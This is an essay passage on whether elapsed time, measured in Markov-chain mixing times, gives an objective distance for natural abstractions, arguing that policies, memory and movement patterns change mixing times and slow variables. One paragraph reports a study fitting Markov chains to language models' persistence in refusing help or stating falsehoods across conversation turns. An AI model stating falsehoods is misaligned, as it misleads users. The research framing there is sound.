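# Time as a measure of distance in an agent's experience, and how policies and change undermine it

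## Elapsed time as distance, and the argument that depends on it

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail but keeps enough to make predictions. Some theories of abstraction use distance to explain what to keep. In these theories, the summary of one part of the world is the information about that part that still makes a difference far away. The distance can be in space or in time. For anything that arrives in sequence, such as the observations and actions in an agent's experience, elapsed time is the obvious candidate. Two moments are then far apart when the earlier one has little bearing on the later one.

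An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its actions help produce what it later observes, so elapsed time may not measure distance as well for an agent as it does for something like a gas. How serious this doubt is depends on exact definitions and on an argument with three premises.

### Information at a distance

The theory comes mainly from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. One of his examples in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* is a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The route through the Bay Area affects the route within Los Angeles only through the choice of highway for the middle leg and the rough time of arrival. In another example, the distance is in time. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, makes a long series of random changes, and its users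 take samples from well-separated steps because those are roughly independent. Wentworth explains in *Public Static* that, in general, many noisy variables lie between things that are far apart, and the noise wipes out the fine detail.

He also proposes a larger claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he explains that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this work by three other researchers, illustrates the idea with a mouse that flees from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, since noise swamps such small effects before they reach it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse,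 and they would matter to almost any other creature nearby. Whether an abstraction is natural therefore depends on what counts as far away, and if distance varied with the observer, the summaries could vary too.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's central result, in *The Telephone Theorem*, is named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the whisper after n steps. Each person hears only the previous person's whisper, so Mₙ screens off everything earlier, meaning that once Mₙ is known, the earlier whispers don't help predict the next one. Physical influence has the same structure because it has to travel through whatever lies in between. Many layers of air separate a toaster from a thermometer across the kitchen, and each layer corresponds to one whisper.

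The proof uses the mutual information between Mₙ and M₀, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so the mutual information never rises from one layer to the next. It also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts finite it must approach a limit, and near that limit almost nothing is lost per layer. Wentworth then shows that two neighbouring layers hold exactly the same information about M₀ only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and that shared value contains all of the information. Roughly, this means that only perfectly conserved quantities get through in the long run. In the game, such a quantity might be the length of the message, if every player preserved it.

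His example for time is a box of gas, where the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions amplify small uncertainties so quickly that a molecule's exact current position is soon useless for prediction. The energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same, and they are all we can learn from the present about the distant future. Elapsed time works well as a distance here, and using it leads to the same summary that physicists already use.

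The rough version of the theorem needs some care, though. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review, points out that fₙ is the probability distribution over M₀ given Mₙ. The theorem therefore means that, far enough along the chain, one more layer makes almost no difference to what one would infer about the start. It sets no limit on the size of the surviving summary, and it holds even for a chain that preserves everything. It also doesn't require any quantity to be exactly conserved at a finite stage. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an old one, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, throws the old one away, and repeats this with every piece. No length is ever copied exactly, but information about the original length survives in the average because the errors average out over more and more pieces.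 Together, the 2ⁿ pieces at layer n are as informative as one measurement of the original with error σ√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ), which is below σ for every n.

A bigger problem with using the theorem to measure distance is that it concerns a limit of infinitely many layers. *Natural Abstractions* objects that most interesting abstractions belong to finite distances. The rotation speed of a gear matters to a person a few feet away, but noise washes it out in another galaxy or the far future. The theorem also has no unit of distance. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, observed that layers can lie close together or far apart, so a count of layers cannot distinguish three units from ten. Wentworth agreed, and described choosing the layers as "defining what far away means". Different choices can also give different summaries. For example, a house with a directional antenna sends a television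 show along one line and nothing along the others.

Time looks more promising as a measure of distance. Moments come in a single order, so nobody has to choose a direction. The missing unit might come from the rate at which a process's dependence on its past fades, which the theory of Markov chains defines precisely.

### Markov chains, mixing and slow variables

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. If there are finitely many states, a table P describes the process, and its entry P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. A *stationary distribution* is a probability distribution over states that stays the same from one step to the next, even as the process keeps moving between states.

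*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no state in common. The *mixing time* is the number of steps needed, from every starting state, to bring the distribution over states within a total variation distance of 1/4 from the stationary distribution. *Mixing times of Markov Chains*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, introduces the subject with card shuffling. The states are the possible orders of the deck, the stationary distribution gives every order the same probability, and the mixing time is the number of shuffles that brings the deck reasonably close to it. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, but the choice matters little because the distance is at most 1/2 to the power k after k mixing times, which is less than a thousandth after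 ten.

*Forgetting* is a slightly wider notion, in which the differences between two starting points fade. If two copies of a process start in different states and their distributions converge to each other, someone who sees only the later state can no longer tell where the process started. This can happen even when the common distribution keeps shifting and no stationary distribution exists.

Some features of a state fade faster than others. A *slow variable* is a function of the state whose value changes little per step, so it still carries information after long delays. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes much the same idea, using the example of a stick measured n times, each time with error σ. Each round draws a new length at random from the distribution the measurements imply, then draws n new measurements of that length. The average measurement drifts by about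 σ/√n per round and, like any random walk, by about σ√(T/n) over T rounds. Wentworth counts the average as approximately conserved when n is much larger than T, but nothing of its initial value remains when T is much larger than n. Slow variables are thus a finite-time counterpart to the conserved quantities in the Telephone Theorem.

A Markov chain doesn't include choices, so the standard model for an agent is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, and the probability P(y | x, a) of moving to state y after taking action a in state x. (The usual definition also includes rewards, which aren't needed here.) A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given the current state or its whole history. Once the policy is fixed, the sequence of states is a random process. If the policy depends only on the current state, and the agent takes action a in state x with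 probability π(a | x), the probability of moving from x to y is the sum over actions of π(a | x) · P(y | x, a). These probabilities define an ordinary Markov chain, the *induced chain*. If the policy depends on the history, the process can be treated as a Markov chain only if the state includes the relevant memory.

### The two-room world

The smallest useful example has two rooms, A and B. At each step the agent switches rooms with probability θ and stays with probability 1 − θ. By symmetry, the stationary distribution gives each room probability ½.

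Suppose that the agent starts in A, and let pₜ be the probability that it is in A after t steps. To be in A one step later, it must either be there already and stay, or be in B and cross:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − θ)pₜ + θ(1 − pₜ).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

pₜ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2θ)(pₜ − ½).

The gap between pₜ and ½ begins at ½, and every step multiplies it by 1 − 2θ. With only two states, the total variation distance is just the size of the gap, so after t steps

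distance from the uniform distribution = ½|1 − 2θ|ᵗ.

Starting in B gives the same result. The distance falls to 1/4 or less once |1 − 2θ|ᵗ is at most ½. For θ = 0.01, the mixing time is 35 steps, since 0.98³⁴ is about 0.503 and 0.98³⁵ is about 0.493. It is 4 steps for θ = 0.1 and 347 steps for θ = 0.001.

The table below is for θ = 0.01. Its last column gives the mutual information between the agent's first room and its current one, assuming the agent was equally likely to start in either room.

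| Steps | Probability of being in the starting room | Distance from uniform | Information about the start (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.919 |
| 35 | 0.747 | 0.247 | 0.183 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 350 | 0.5004 | 0.0004 | less than 0.000001 |

The last column shows the quantity that levels off in the Telephone Theorem. Here it levels off at zero for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, so no information about the starting room remains in the infinite limit. Knowing the starting room can help only during the first few mixing times.

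A coin example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is the same chain as the two-room world. Someone tosses a coin, records the result, and then repeatedly redraws the coin given the record and the record given the coin. If the record is always right, the first result never changes. If it is wrong one time in ten, each full round turns the coin over with probability θ = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and after 100 rounds the distance from uniform is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

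The factor 1 − 2θ is an eigenvalue of P. If we assign a number to each state and then replace each number by its expected value one step later, the list of numbers is an eigenvector when this only multiplies the whole list by a constant, and that constant is its eigenvalue. In every chain, a list that gives all states the same number has eigenvalue 1, but it does not distinguish between states. In the two-room world, the other eigenvector is +1 for A and −1 for B. From A, the expected value one step later is (1 − θ) − θ = 1 − 2θ, and from B it is the negative of that. This second eigenvalue (the largest in size after 1) sets the rate of forgetting, and its eigenvector gives the slow variable, which is the room the agent is in. When θ is close to 1, the eigenvalue is close to −1. The agent then crosses at almost every step, and the variable that persists is the combination of the room and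 whether the number of steps is odd or even.

With only two states, the room is the only information that can be lost over time, so this example adds two corners to each room, and the agent picks one of them at random at every step. The transition matrix for the four states has eigenvalues 1, 1 − 2θ, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 1 − 2θ is +1 in both corners of A and −1 in both corners of B. At θ = 0.01, the current room still helps predict the agent's position twenty steps ahead, and even dozens of steps ahead, while the current corner is no help after a single step.

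In larger chains the mixing time depends on more than the second eigenvalue, but one slow variable is enough to make it long. If a chain converges to a single stationary distribution and has an eigenvalue λ other than 1, its mixing time is at least (1/(1 − |λ|) − 1) × ln 2. For λ = 0.98 this bound is just under 34 steps, close to the actual mixing time of 35.

### The argument

Together, these pieces form an argument for using elapsed time as a distance. The argument is a reconstruction and goes well beyond the Telephone Theorem.

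1. An agent's experience comes from one process with definite probabilities.
2. That process settles down and forgets its start.
3. Its rate of forgetting and its slow variables are facts about the world and not about the observer.

Therefore elapsed time, measured in mixing times, is an objective distance, and the variables that persist over that distance are natural. For example, 70 steps at θ = 0.01 and 8 steps at θ = 0.1 cover about the same distance, since each is two mixing times.

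Premise 1 requires states detailed enough that, given the present state, the past doesn't help predict the next one. It also requires a single table of transition probabilities that stays the same at every step, though the agent need not know the table. For the box of gas, the laws of physics determine these probabilities. In a Markov decision process, they also depend on the action, so there is a single table only if the agent follows one fixed policy throughout the measurement.

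Premise 2 relies on the standard conditions for ergodicity. *Mixing times of Markov Chains* calls a chain ergodic if every state is reachable from every other, if the possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than 1, and if the expected return time is finite. (With finitely many states, the last condition follows from the first.) In an ergodic chain, the probability of being in each state approaches its stationary value regardless of the starting state. The two-room world is ergodic except at θ = 0, where the agent never leaves its first room, and at θ = 1, where it switches rooms at every step. When θ = 1, anyone who knows the current room and the number of steps can always work out the starting room.

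For the mixing time to be a usable unit, premise 2 must require both convergence and a mixing time that is short compared with the agent's lifetime. If an agent lives for a thousand steps in a world that takes a million to mix, no two moments in its life are far apart. Wentworth notes in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that the time for Markov chain Monte Carlo to converge often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a large model keeps a good deal of information about its start over any practical number of steps.

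Premise 3 requires any two agents who study the same environment to find the same mixing time and the same slow variables, whatever they want and however they behave. Part of this is easy to grant. *Natural Abstractions* objects that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables, since the positions of two particles can share information that vanishes when the pair is described by its centre of mass and separation. The mixing time of a complete chain is safer in this respect, because renaming the states doesn't change the eigenvalues. The rest of the premise matters because slow variables could serve as shared concepts if every agent found the same ones. *Natural Latents* (2025), which also discusses timescale separation in a Markov chain, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that one agent's concepts will translate into another's. In the two-room world,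 θ would have to be a property of the building that any occupant would discover.

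## The mixing time belongs to the policy and the environment together

So far, θ in the two-room world has been a given number. Now suppose the agent controls it. The agent has two actions, *stay* and *switch*, which always succeed, and its policy is to switch with probability θ in either room. For each θ, the induced chain is the same as before. Every row of the table below describes the same building under a different policy.

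| θ | Average length of a visit to a room (steps) | Mixing time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always stay) | endless | never mixes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 347 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 (always switch) | 1 | never mixes |

A policy's mixing time in an environment is the mixing time of the chain that the policy induces there. Thirty-five steps is one mixing time for an agent with θ = 0.01, 35 mixing times for one with θ = 0.25, and about a tenth of a mixing time for one with θ = 0.001.

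The agent can also switch rooms with different probabilities, α in A and β in B, which makes the second eigenvalue 1 − α − β. The policy "go to A and stay there" has α = 0 and β = 1, so the eigenvalue is 0. The chain mixes in one step because the agent is then in A wherever it began.

The building still limits the mixing time. If a slippery floor makes every action fail one time in a hundred, θ must stay between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent that treats the rooms alike then has a mixing time between 1 and 35 steps, depending on its policy.

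This is a problem for premise 3, which requires any two agents in the same environment to find the same mixing time. Agents who measure it from their own experience will disagree if they behave differently. But because the mixing time depends on the acting agent's behavior, two observers will agree if they watch the same agent follow the same policy.

### Policies that never mix

The chains in the first and last rows of the table fail to mix for different reasons. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. Under "always stay", each room is its own recurrent class, so the agent remains in the room where it starts. Under "always switch", there is only one recurrent class, but the chain is periodic, which here means that the agent can return to a room only after an even number of steps.

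Reinforcement learning theorists usually exclude both cases by assumption. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) assume that every *stationary policy* (one that depends only on the current state and stays the same over time) induces an aperiodic chain with a single recurrent class, and that this class is recurrent under every other policy. Each policy then has exactly one stationary distribution, and its long-run average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Without this, it is hard even to say which policy is best. In *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) make the stronger assumption that every policy induces an ergodic chain, so the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy.

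These assumptions are very restrictive. The policies "go to A and stay there" and "go to B and stay there" each have a single recurrent class, but the classes are different rooms, so an environment that allows both policies violates the first assumption. So does any environment where an agent can reliably settle in either of two places, as a person choosing between two cities can.

Riemer and colleagues mention a standard repair, which is to add a small constant ε to every transition probability and rescale. In the two-room world, an agent that always tries to stay would then switch rooms with probability ε/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.001 its mixing time is 347 steps, and with ε = 0.000001 it is about 347,000. The mixing time is now finite, but it depends almost entirely on ε, which the theorist chose. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate how abrupt the change is with a chain that cycles through its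 states in a fixed order. It never converges, but a nearly identical chain with a small probability of pausing in each state does.

The repair can also change a policy's long-run reward by much more than ε. Riemer and colleagues say the change is of order ε for every stationary policy, which is right for a policy that already has a single recurrent class. But suppose the agent earns 1 per step in A and nothing in B, starts in A, and always chooses to stay. Its long-run average reward is 1 without the repair and ½ with it, however small ε is, because the agent eventually slips into B and spends half its time there.

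### Mixing times measured through rewards

Riemer and colleagues state that a mixing time depends on the policy and is "not simply a property of the environment itself". Their experiments use the *return mixing time*, a variant that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced. For a chosen tolerance, it is the smallest number of steps h such that, from every starting state, the average reward over h or more steps is within that tolerance of the policy's long-run average.

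The return mixing time can differ a great deal from the ordinary mixing time. With the same reward of 1 per step in A and nothing in B, the long-run average is ½, and a tolerance of 10% of that is 0.05. For θ = 0.01, an agent that starts in A can expect its average over h steps, counting the first, to exceed ½ by 25(1 − 0.98ʰ)/h. This excess takes 500 steps to fall to 0.05, although the mixing time is 35 steps. An agent that always switches never mixes, but its return mixing time is only 10 steps because rewarded and unrewarded steps alternate. If both rooms gave the same reward, the return mixing time would be one step for every policy, so it depends on the reward as well as on the policy and the environment.

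To measure it on a larger scale, Riemer and colleagues joined seven Atari video games, including Pong and Breakout, into one long environment. They did the same with five tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which simulated bodies learn to run or swim. They used publicly available policies that already performed well instead of training new ones, and switched to the right policy whenever the task changed. Each task lasted a fixed number of steps, τ, and the next was chosen at random. The runs lasted 1,000 × τ steps, and the results are averages over a sample of starting states, not worst cases.

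With seven games of 10,000 steps each, the return mixing time was longer than the 70,000 steps of one full round unless the tolerance was looser than about 30%. At a tolerance of 10%, it grew roughly linearly as the researchers went from two to four to six games of 1,000 steps. It also grew linearly with τ, which they varied from 1,000 to 30,000. They then extrapolated to a common setup in research on *continual learning*, where an agent must learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. For this setup, which has six games of 50 million steps each, they estimated a mixing time of about 5 billion steps at a tolerance of 10% and 15 billion at 5%, or roughly 17 and 50 full rounds.

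These numbers are weak evidence of how much the policy matters, because the task switches followed a schedule. The agent could not reach Breakout sooner by finishing Pong faster, so no policy could shorten the wait. It is as if a caretaker moved the agent between the two rooms every τ steps, whatever it did. The experiment therefore mainly measures the environment's share of the mixing time, in a case where that share is unusually large. The schedule also makes the ordinary mixing time useless here. Predicting the next step requires knowing how long the current game has left, so the full state includes a clock, which makes the chain periodic.

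The results are also difficult to read as rates of forgetting because the published procedure estimates the average reward from each sampled state using only the single run that followed it, so ordinary luck counts as slow mixing. Fair coin tosses have no memory, but it still takes about a hundred of them for the typical error in the share of heads to fall to 10% of ½. The error from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the tolerance would quadruple the time if luck were the only cause, whereas it would double the time if lingering effects of the start were the only cause. The estimates of 5 and 15 billion steps differ by a factor of three, which suggests a mixture of both.

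### A correction to the diameter bound

Riemer and colleagues support their theory with a lower bound from a textbook by David Levin and Yuval Peres: twice the mixing time is at least the diameter of the chain. They define the diameter as the largest expected number of steps the policy takes to get from one state to another. The bound is false under that definition. In the two-room world with θ = 0.01, the agent takes 100 steps on average to reach the other room, but twice the mixing time is 70.

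The bound does hold for the *graph diameter*. In this graph, a line joins two states whenever the chain can move directly from one to the other in either direction, and the diameter L is the number of lines on the shortest path between the two states that are furthest apart. In fewer than L/2 steps, the process cannot reach any common state from both ends. The distributions from the two starting states are then at a total variation distance of 1, so they cannot both be within 1/4 of the same stationary distribution. The mixing time is therefore at least L/2. The bound fails for expected times, whatever constant factor is used. For example, an agent that jumps to a random one of 1,000 rooms at every step mixes in one step but needs about 1,000 to find a particular room.

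Another bound in the same paper is sound and fits the problem better. For any region where the chain spends at most half of its time in the long run, the mixing time is at least a quarter of the average length of a visit. In the two-room world, this gives at least 250 steps for θ = 0.001, 25 for θ = 0.01 and 1 for θ = 0.25. The actual values are 347, 35 and 1. By this bound, mixing is slow when something keeps the agent in one such region for a long time. In the two-room world the cause is the agent's policy, which rarely moves it, and in the Atari experiment it was the schedule.

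With this correction, theory predicts slower mixing in the Atari experiments as τ grows, because longer games mean longer visits. But any game could follow any other, so adding games lengthens neither the visits nor the graph distance between one game and the next. The linear growth of mixing time with the number of games is therefore a finding about these policies and rewards, and neither bound guarantees it.

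### Memory as part of the state

All the policies so far depend only on the current room. If an agent also uses its memory, the states of the induced chain must include the contents of that memory. This is routine when the memory has a fixed length. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), which uses Markov chains to analyse the reasoning of language models, notes that a chain whose next step depends on the last k states is equivalent to an ordinary chain with Kᵏ states, where K is the original number of states.

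Memory can slow mixing considerably. For example, an agent might remember its last three rooms, including the current one. At each step it goes to the room that occurs most often among the three with probability 0.9, and to the other room with probability 0.1. Its state is one of 2³ = 8 sequences, and the chain has a second eigenvalue of about 0.968 and a mixing time of 23 steps. If the agent remembers only the current room and follows the same rule, it stays with probability 0.9, which is the case θ = 0.1 with a mixing time of 4 steps. Both agents spend half of their time in each room in the long run. The past affects the agent with the longer memory for much more than three steps because each move tends to repeat the majority room, and a single move to the other room rarely changes the majority.

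Riemer, Khetarpal and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, prove a general link between mixing time and *context length*, the amount of recent experience on which a policy depends. Their result applies to large environments where the agent sees only part of the state and the problem consists of hidden sub-tasks. A longer context helps the agent deal with what it cannot see, but it can also make the policy mix more slowly, and the policy then takes longer to evaluate and therefore to improve. A longer context does not always slow mixing, because the policy can ignore most of it.

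The paper also reports experiments with Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The details here come from a machine-written summary by AI Paper Reviewer, so they deserve caution. The summary describes average mixing times over 100 runs for Transformers and simpler types of policy, with context lengths from 1 to 10. The experiments compare policies that earn similar rewards, so that differences in mixing time don't merely reflect differences in skill. Longer contexts generally went with longer mixing times, especially among the policies that earned the most.

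### Agents built on language models

For an agent built on a language model, the memory is mostly text. *Position* (2025), a paper on how such agents differ from traditional ones, points out that the model keeps no record between calls, so it can use earlier events only if they are included in its input again. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which all earlier actions and observations stay in the input permanently. The full state of such an agent never repeats. Two runs with different first entries stay different as long as nothing is deleted, so the distance between their distributions stays at 1 and the chain never mixes.

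A limit on the length of the input changes this. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) describes the simplest kind of limit, a window that keeps only the m most recent observations. Even then, the start can keep influencing the agent long after it has left the window, as with the agent that follows the majority of its last three rooms. *The Pensieve Paradigm* proposes an agent that takes notes and removes parts of its own input as it works, so its own decisions partly determine what it forgets and how quickly.

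The published measurements mostly concern how well an agent uses a record, rather than whether it keeps one. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave language models logs of events that granted or withdrew permissions, and asked whether a service was currently allowed to write to a database. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.83 with logs of 8 events but 0.48 with logs of 256, where guessing would score 0.5. The much larger gpt-oss-120b still scored 0.95 at 256 events and 0.87 at 1,024. Every log contained all the relevant information, so how much a log of a given length could contribute to a decision depended on the model reading it.

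The form of the memory mattered too. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B keep a summary of the current permissions and rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events the model did no better than guessing, largely because it had dropped entries it treated as inactive. On the same events, it scored 0.80 when it only interpreted each line and ordinary code updated the record. These results measure memory, not mixing time, but they show how much the persistence of the past depends on the agent's design.

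In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a mixing time. They asked three open language models series of questions in simulated conversations and recorded whether each answer showed a behaviour such as refusing to help or stating something false. They then fitted a Markov chain with two states, "present" and "absent". The second eigenvalue of such a chain is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus 1. The sum averaged 1.31, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.31, and was almost 1.6 for refusals. Their average probabilities imply a mixing time of two or three turns for refusal and one turn for the other behaviours.

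These short times apply only to the label, and the whole conversation may preserve much that the label leaves out. The persistence may also come partly from the questions. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar harmful requests in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the carryover became weaker. Here too, the rate depends on both the model and what it encounters.

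### Choosing a reference policy

One could try to give each environment a single mixing time by agreeing on a reference policy. Riemer and colleagues favour something like this in their 2021 paper, arguing that the environment's contribution shows only in the mixing times of extreme policies such as the optimal one. The optimal policy also matters in practice because, according to a result of Kearns and Singh that they cite, its mixing time sets a lower limit on the time any algorithm needs to learn.

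But which policy is optimal depends on the reward. If the agent is rewarded for being in A, the best policy is to go there and stay, which mixes in one step. If it is rewarded for each crossing, the best policy is always to switch, and if it is penalized for each crossing, the best policy is always to stay put. Neither of these policies ever mixes. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, so the definition doesn't give a single mixing time. Agents with different goals would therefore assign different distances to the same building.

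A uniformly random policy requires no reward, but its mixing time depends on how finely someone divides the agent's behaviour into actions. With two actions, *stay* and *switch*, θ = ½ and the mixing time is one step. If the list instead has 99 ways of staying, such as sitting, reading and looking out of the window, and one way of leaving, θ falls to 0.01 and the mixing time rises to 35 steps. With 999 ways of staying, the mixing time is 347 steps, even though the rooms and the door are unchanged.

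A third option is the policy that collected the data. *MINT* (2026), which deals with evaluating one policy from the experience of another, defines the mixing time using the data-collecting policy, with the usual threshold of 1/4. This suits a statistician who wants to know how much independent information a data set contains. But as a measure of distance, it depends on how that policy behaved. Records of an occupant who rarely left the room and of one who paced about would give different distances for the same building.

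Even then, the mixing time is hard to estimate from recorded experience, as *MINT* notes. Patel, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, report the same difficulty in environments with many states. Zahavy and colleagues show how not knowing the mixing time can slow sampling. A learner that knows it can run the chain for about that long and get a sample close to the stationary distribution. Their method for a learner that doesn't know it gives an exact sample, but takes a number of steps on the order of the mixing time multiplied by the number of states.

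Zahavy and colleagues also define a measure that does not depend on the choice of policy, the longest mixing time of any deterministic policy, with a stricter threshold of 1/8. It is 69 steps for the rooms with the slippery floor, but infinite for the rooms with reliable actions, because "always stay" is a deterministic policy. The measure covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, so an agent that remembers its first room and keeps returning to it can exceed any such limit.

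Any of these conventions would let people compare environments, but none would measure distance in a particular agent's experience unless that agent followed the reference policy. Suppose everyone adopted the random policy with two actions, so that one step counted as one mixing time in the two-room world. An agent with θ = 0.001 would have a 91% probability of being in its starting room after 100 steps. The convention would place the start and end of those 100 steps 100 mixing times apart, even though the agent's room at the start would predict its room at the end very well.

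## Which variables are slow depends on how the agent moves

Premise 3 also requires any two agents in the same environment to find the same slow variables. The two-room world is a weak test of this, because its agents could vary in little besides θ. Their slow variable was the room whether θ was 0.001 or 0.01.

Suppose each room again has two corners, one at the north end and one at the south, and the agent now controls both choices. At each step it switches rooms with probability θ and, independently, switches ends with probability κ. Besides 1, the eigenvalues of the induced chain are 1 − 2θ for the room, 1 − 2κ for the end, and (1 − 2θ)(1 − 2κ) for their combination, which is the diagonal of the building the agent is on. With θ = 0.01 and κ = 0.25, the room has eigenvalue 0.98 and the end has 0.5, so the room is the slow variable. For an agent with θ = 0.25 and κ = 0.01, the end is the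 slow variable instead.

A third agent likes an armchair in the north corner of A. When it is in the chair, it leaves with probability 0.01 per step for one of the other three corners, chosen at random. When it is elsewhere, it returns to the chair with probability 0.01 and otherwise picks one of those three corners at random. The only slow variable is now whether the agent is in the chair, with eigenvalue 0.98. The room, the end and the diagonal are no longer eigenvectors, although the room and the end together still determine whether the agent is in the chair.

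A policy can therefore reorder a fixed list of variables, as the first two agents' policies do, or replace the variables on it, as the third agent's does. Both effects appear on a much larger scale in a neuroscience simulation.

### A simulated rat

*Slow feature analysis* is a method for finding slow variables in raw data such as video. Given an input x(t), it looks for a function g whose output y(t) = g(x(t)) has the smallest possible mean squared rate of change,

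Δ(y) = ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over time. A constant would win trivially, so the output must have mean 0 and variance 1. The second function minimizes the same quantity but must be uncorrelated with the first, the third must be uncorrelated with both, and so on, which gives a list of features from slowest to fastest. Each function sees only one moment of the input. It can't make its output slow by averaging over the past, so it has to pick out something that really does change slowly.

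For a Markov chain, these features are closely related to the eigenvectors of P. If the room is coded as +1 or −1, the code changes by 2 with probability θ at each step, so its mean squared change is 4θ, which is twice the gap between 1 and its eigenvalue. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2024) proves the general connection. When a chain is statistically the same forwards and backwards, its slow features are the eigenvectors of P, in order of eigenvalue. When it has a preferred direction, as on a fixed circuit, Slow Feature Analysis in effect averages the chain with its reversal. The change over one step is then only a rough guide to what persists over a long delay.

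Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, applied slow feature analysis to the view of a simulated rat in a rectangular room with sides in the ratio 3:2. Each frame covered 320 degrees around the rat in 320 by 40 colour pixels, or 38,400 numbers. The frames passed through three layers of slow feature analysis, each trained on 100,000 frames. The researchers trained the lower two layers once and retrained only the top layer for each new movement pattern.

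In the simplest pattern, the rat's position and head direction changed at random and independently of each other. The researchers kept the room and the learning method the same but varied the *relative rotational speed*, v, which is the ratio of the rat's typical turning speed, in full turns per second, to its typical moving speed, in room lengths per second. At v = 32, when the rat turned a great deal while covering little ground, the slowest features depended almost entirely on its position. The first increased smoothly from the south of the room to the north and depended on nothing else. At v = 0.08, the slowest features varied in waves with head direction and were nearly the same wherever the rat stood.

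A final layer then turned these waves into more localized responses. At the high speed they resembled those of *place cells*, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, and at the low speed they resembled those of *head-direction cells*, which fire when it faces a particular way. Whether brains learn like this is less certain. Schönfeld and Wiskott (2015), in *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis*, used the same kind of network to replicate six studies of real rats and report that it accounts for the studies' main findings. But Franzius and colleagues mention a possible counterexample, a plus-shaped maze where place cells depended on direction at the centre, even though rats turned more there than in the arms. The case against premise 3 needs only the result about which variables are slow, so it doesn't depend on whether brains learn this way.

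### Why the order changes

The optimal features have a simple form if the rat spends equal time at every position and direction, its movements along the two walls and its turning are uncorrelated, and the method can choose any smooth function. Each feature is then a product of three waves, one along each side of the room and one in direction. The sides have lengths Lx and Ly, l and m count the half-waves along them, and n counts the full cycles of the direction wave in one complete turn of the rat.

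A wave with l half-waves along the first side, scaled to variance 1, is √2 cos(lπx/Lx). Its rate of change is its slope times the rat's velocity in that direction, and the mean square of this is π²l²⟨v_x²⟩/Lx², where v_x is that velocity. The second side gives a similar term. A wave in direction gives n²⟨ω²⟩, where ω is the turning speed in radians per second. Since the movements are uncorrelated, the terms add up. Dividing the sum by π²⟨v_x²⟩/Lx², which is the same for every feature, leaves

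slowness value = l² + (Lx/Ly)²m² + 4v²n².

The 4 appears because a wave in direction must return to its starting value after a full turn, while half a wave is enough to cross the room. A smaller value means a slower feature. In the table, Lx is the longer side, so (Lx/Ly)² is 2.25.

| Feature | Value at v = 32 | Value at v = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a wave along the longer side (l = 1) | 1 | 1 |
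| Half a wave along the shorter side (m = 1) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| One cycle of direction (n = 1) | 4,096 | 0.026 |
| Six cycles of direction (n = 6) | 147,456 | 0.92 |
| Seven cycles of direction (n = 7) | 200,704 | 1.25 |

If Lx is the room's longer side, about 2,200 features of position are slower than any feature that depends on direction at v = 32. At v = 0.08, six harmonics of direction are slower than any feature that depends on position. These make twelve features, because each harmonic has a sine and a cosine. The slowest feature switches from direction to position as v rises past ½, where the rat makes half a turn for every room length it travels. If Lx is the shorter side, the counts are about 4,900 features of position at v = 32 and four harmonics of direction at v = 0.08.

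The candidate functions are the same at every speed, because v affects only their slowness values. The two simulated rats are therefore like the first two agents in the four corners, which had the same variables in different orders.

### When the variables themselves change

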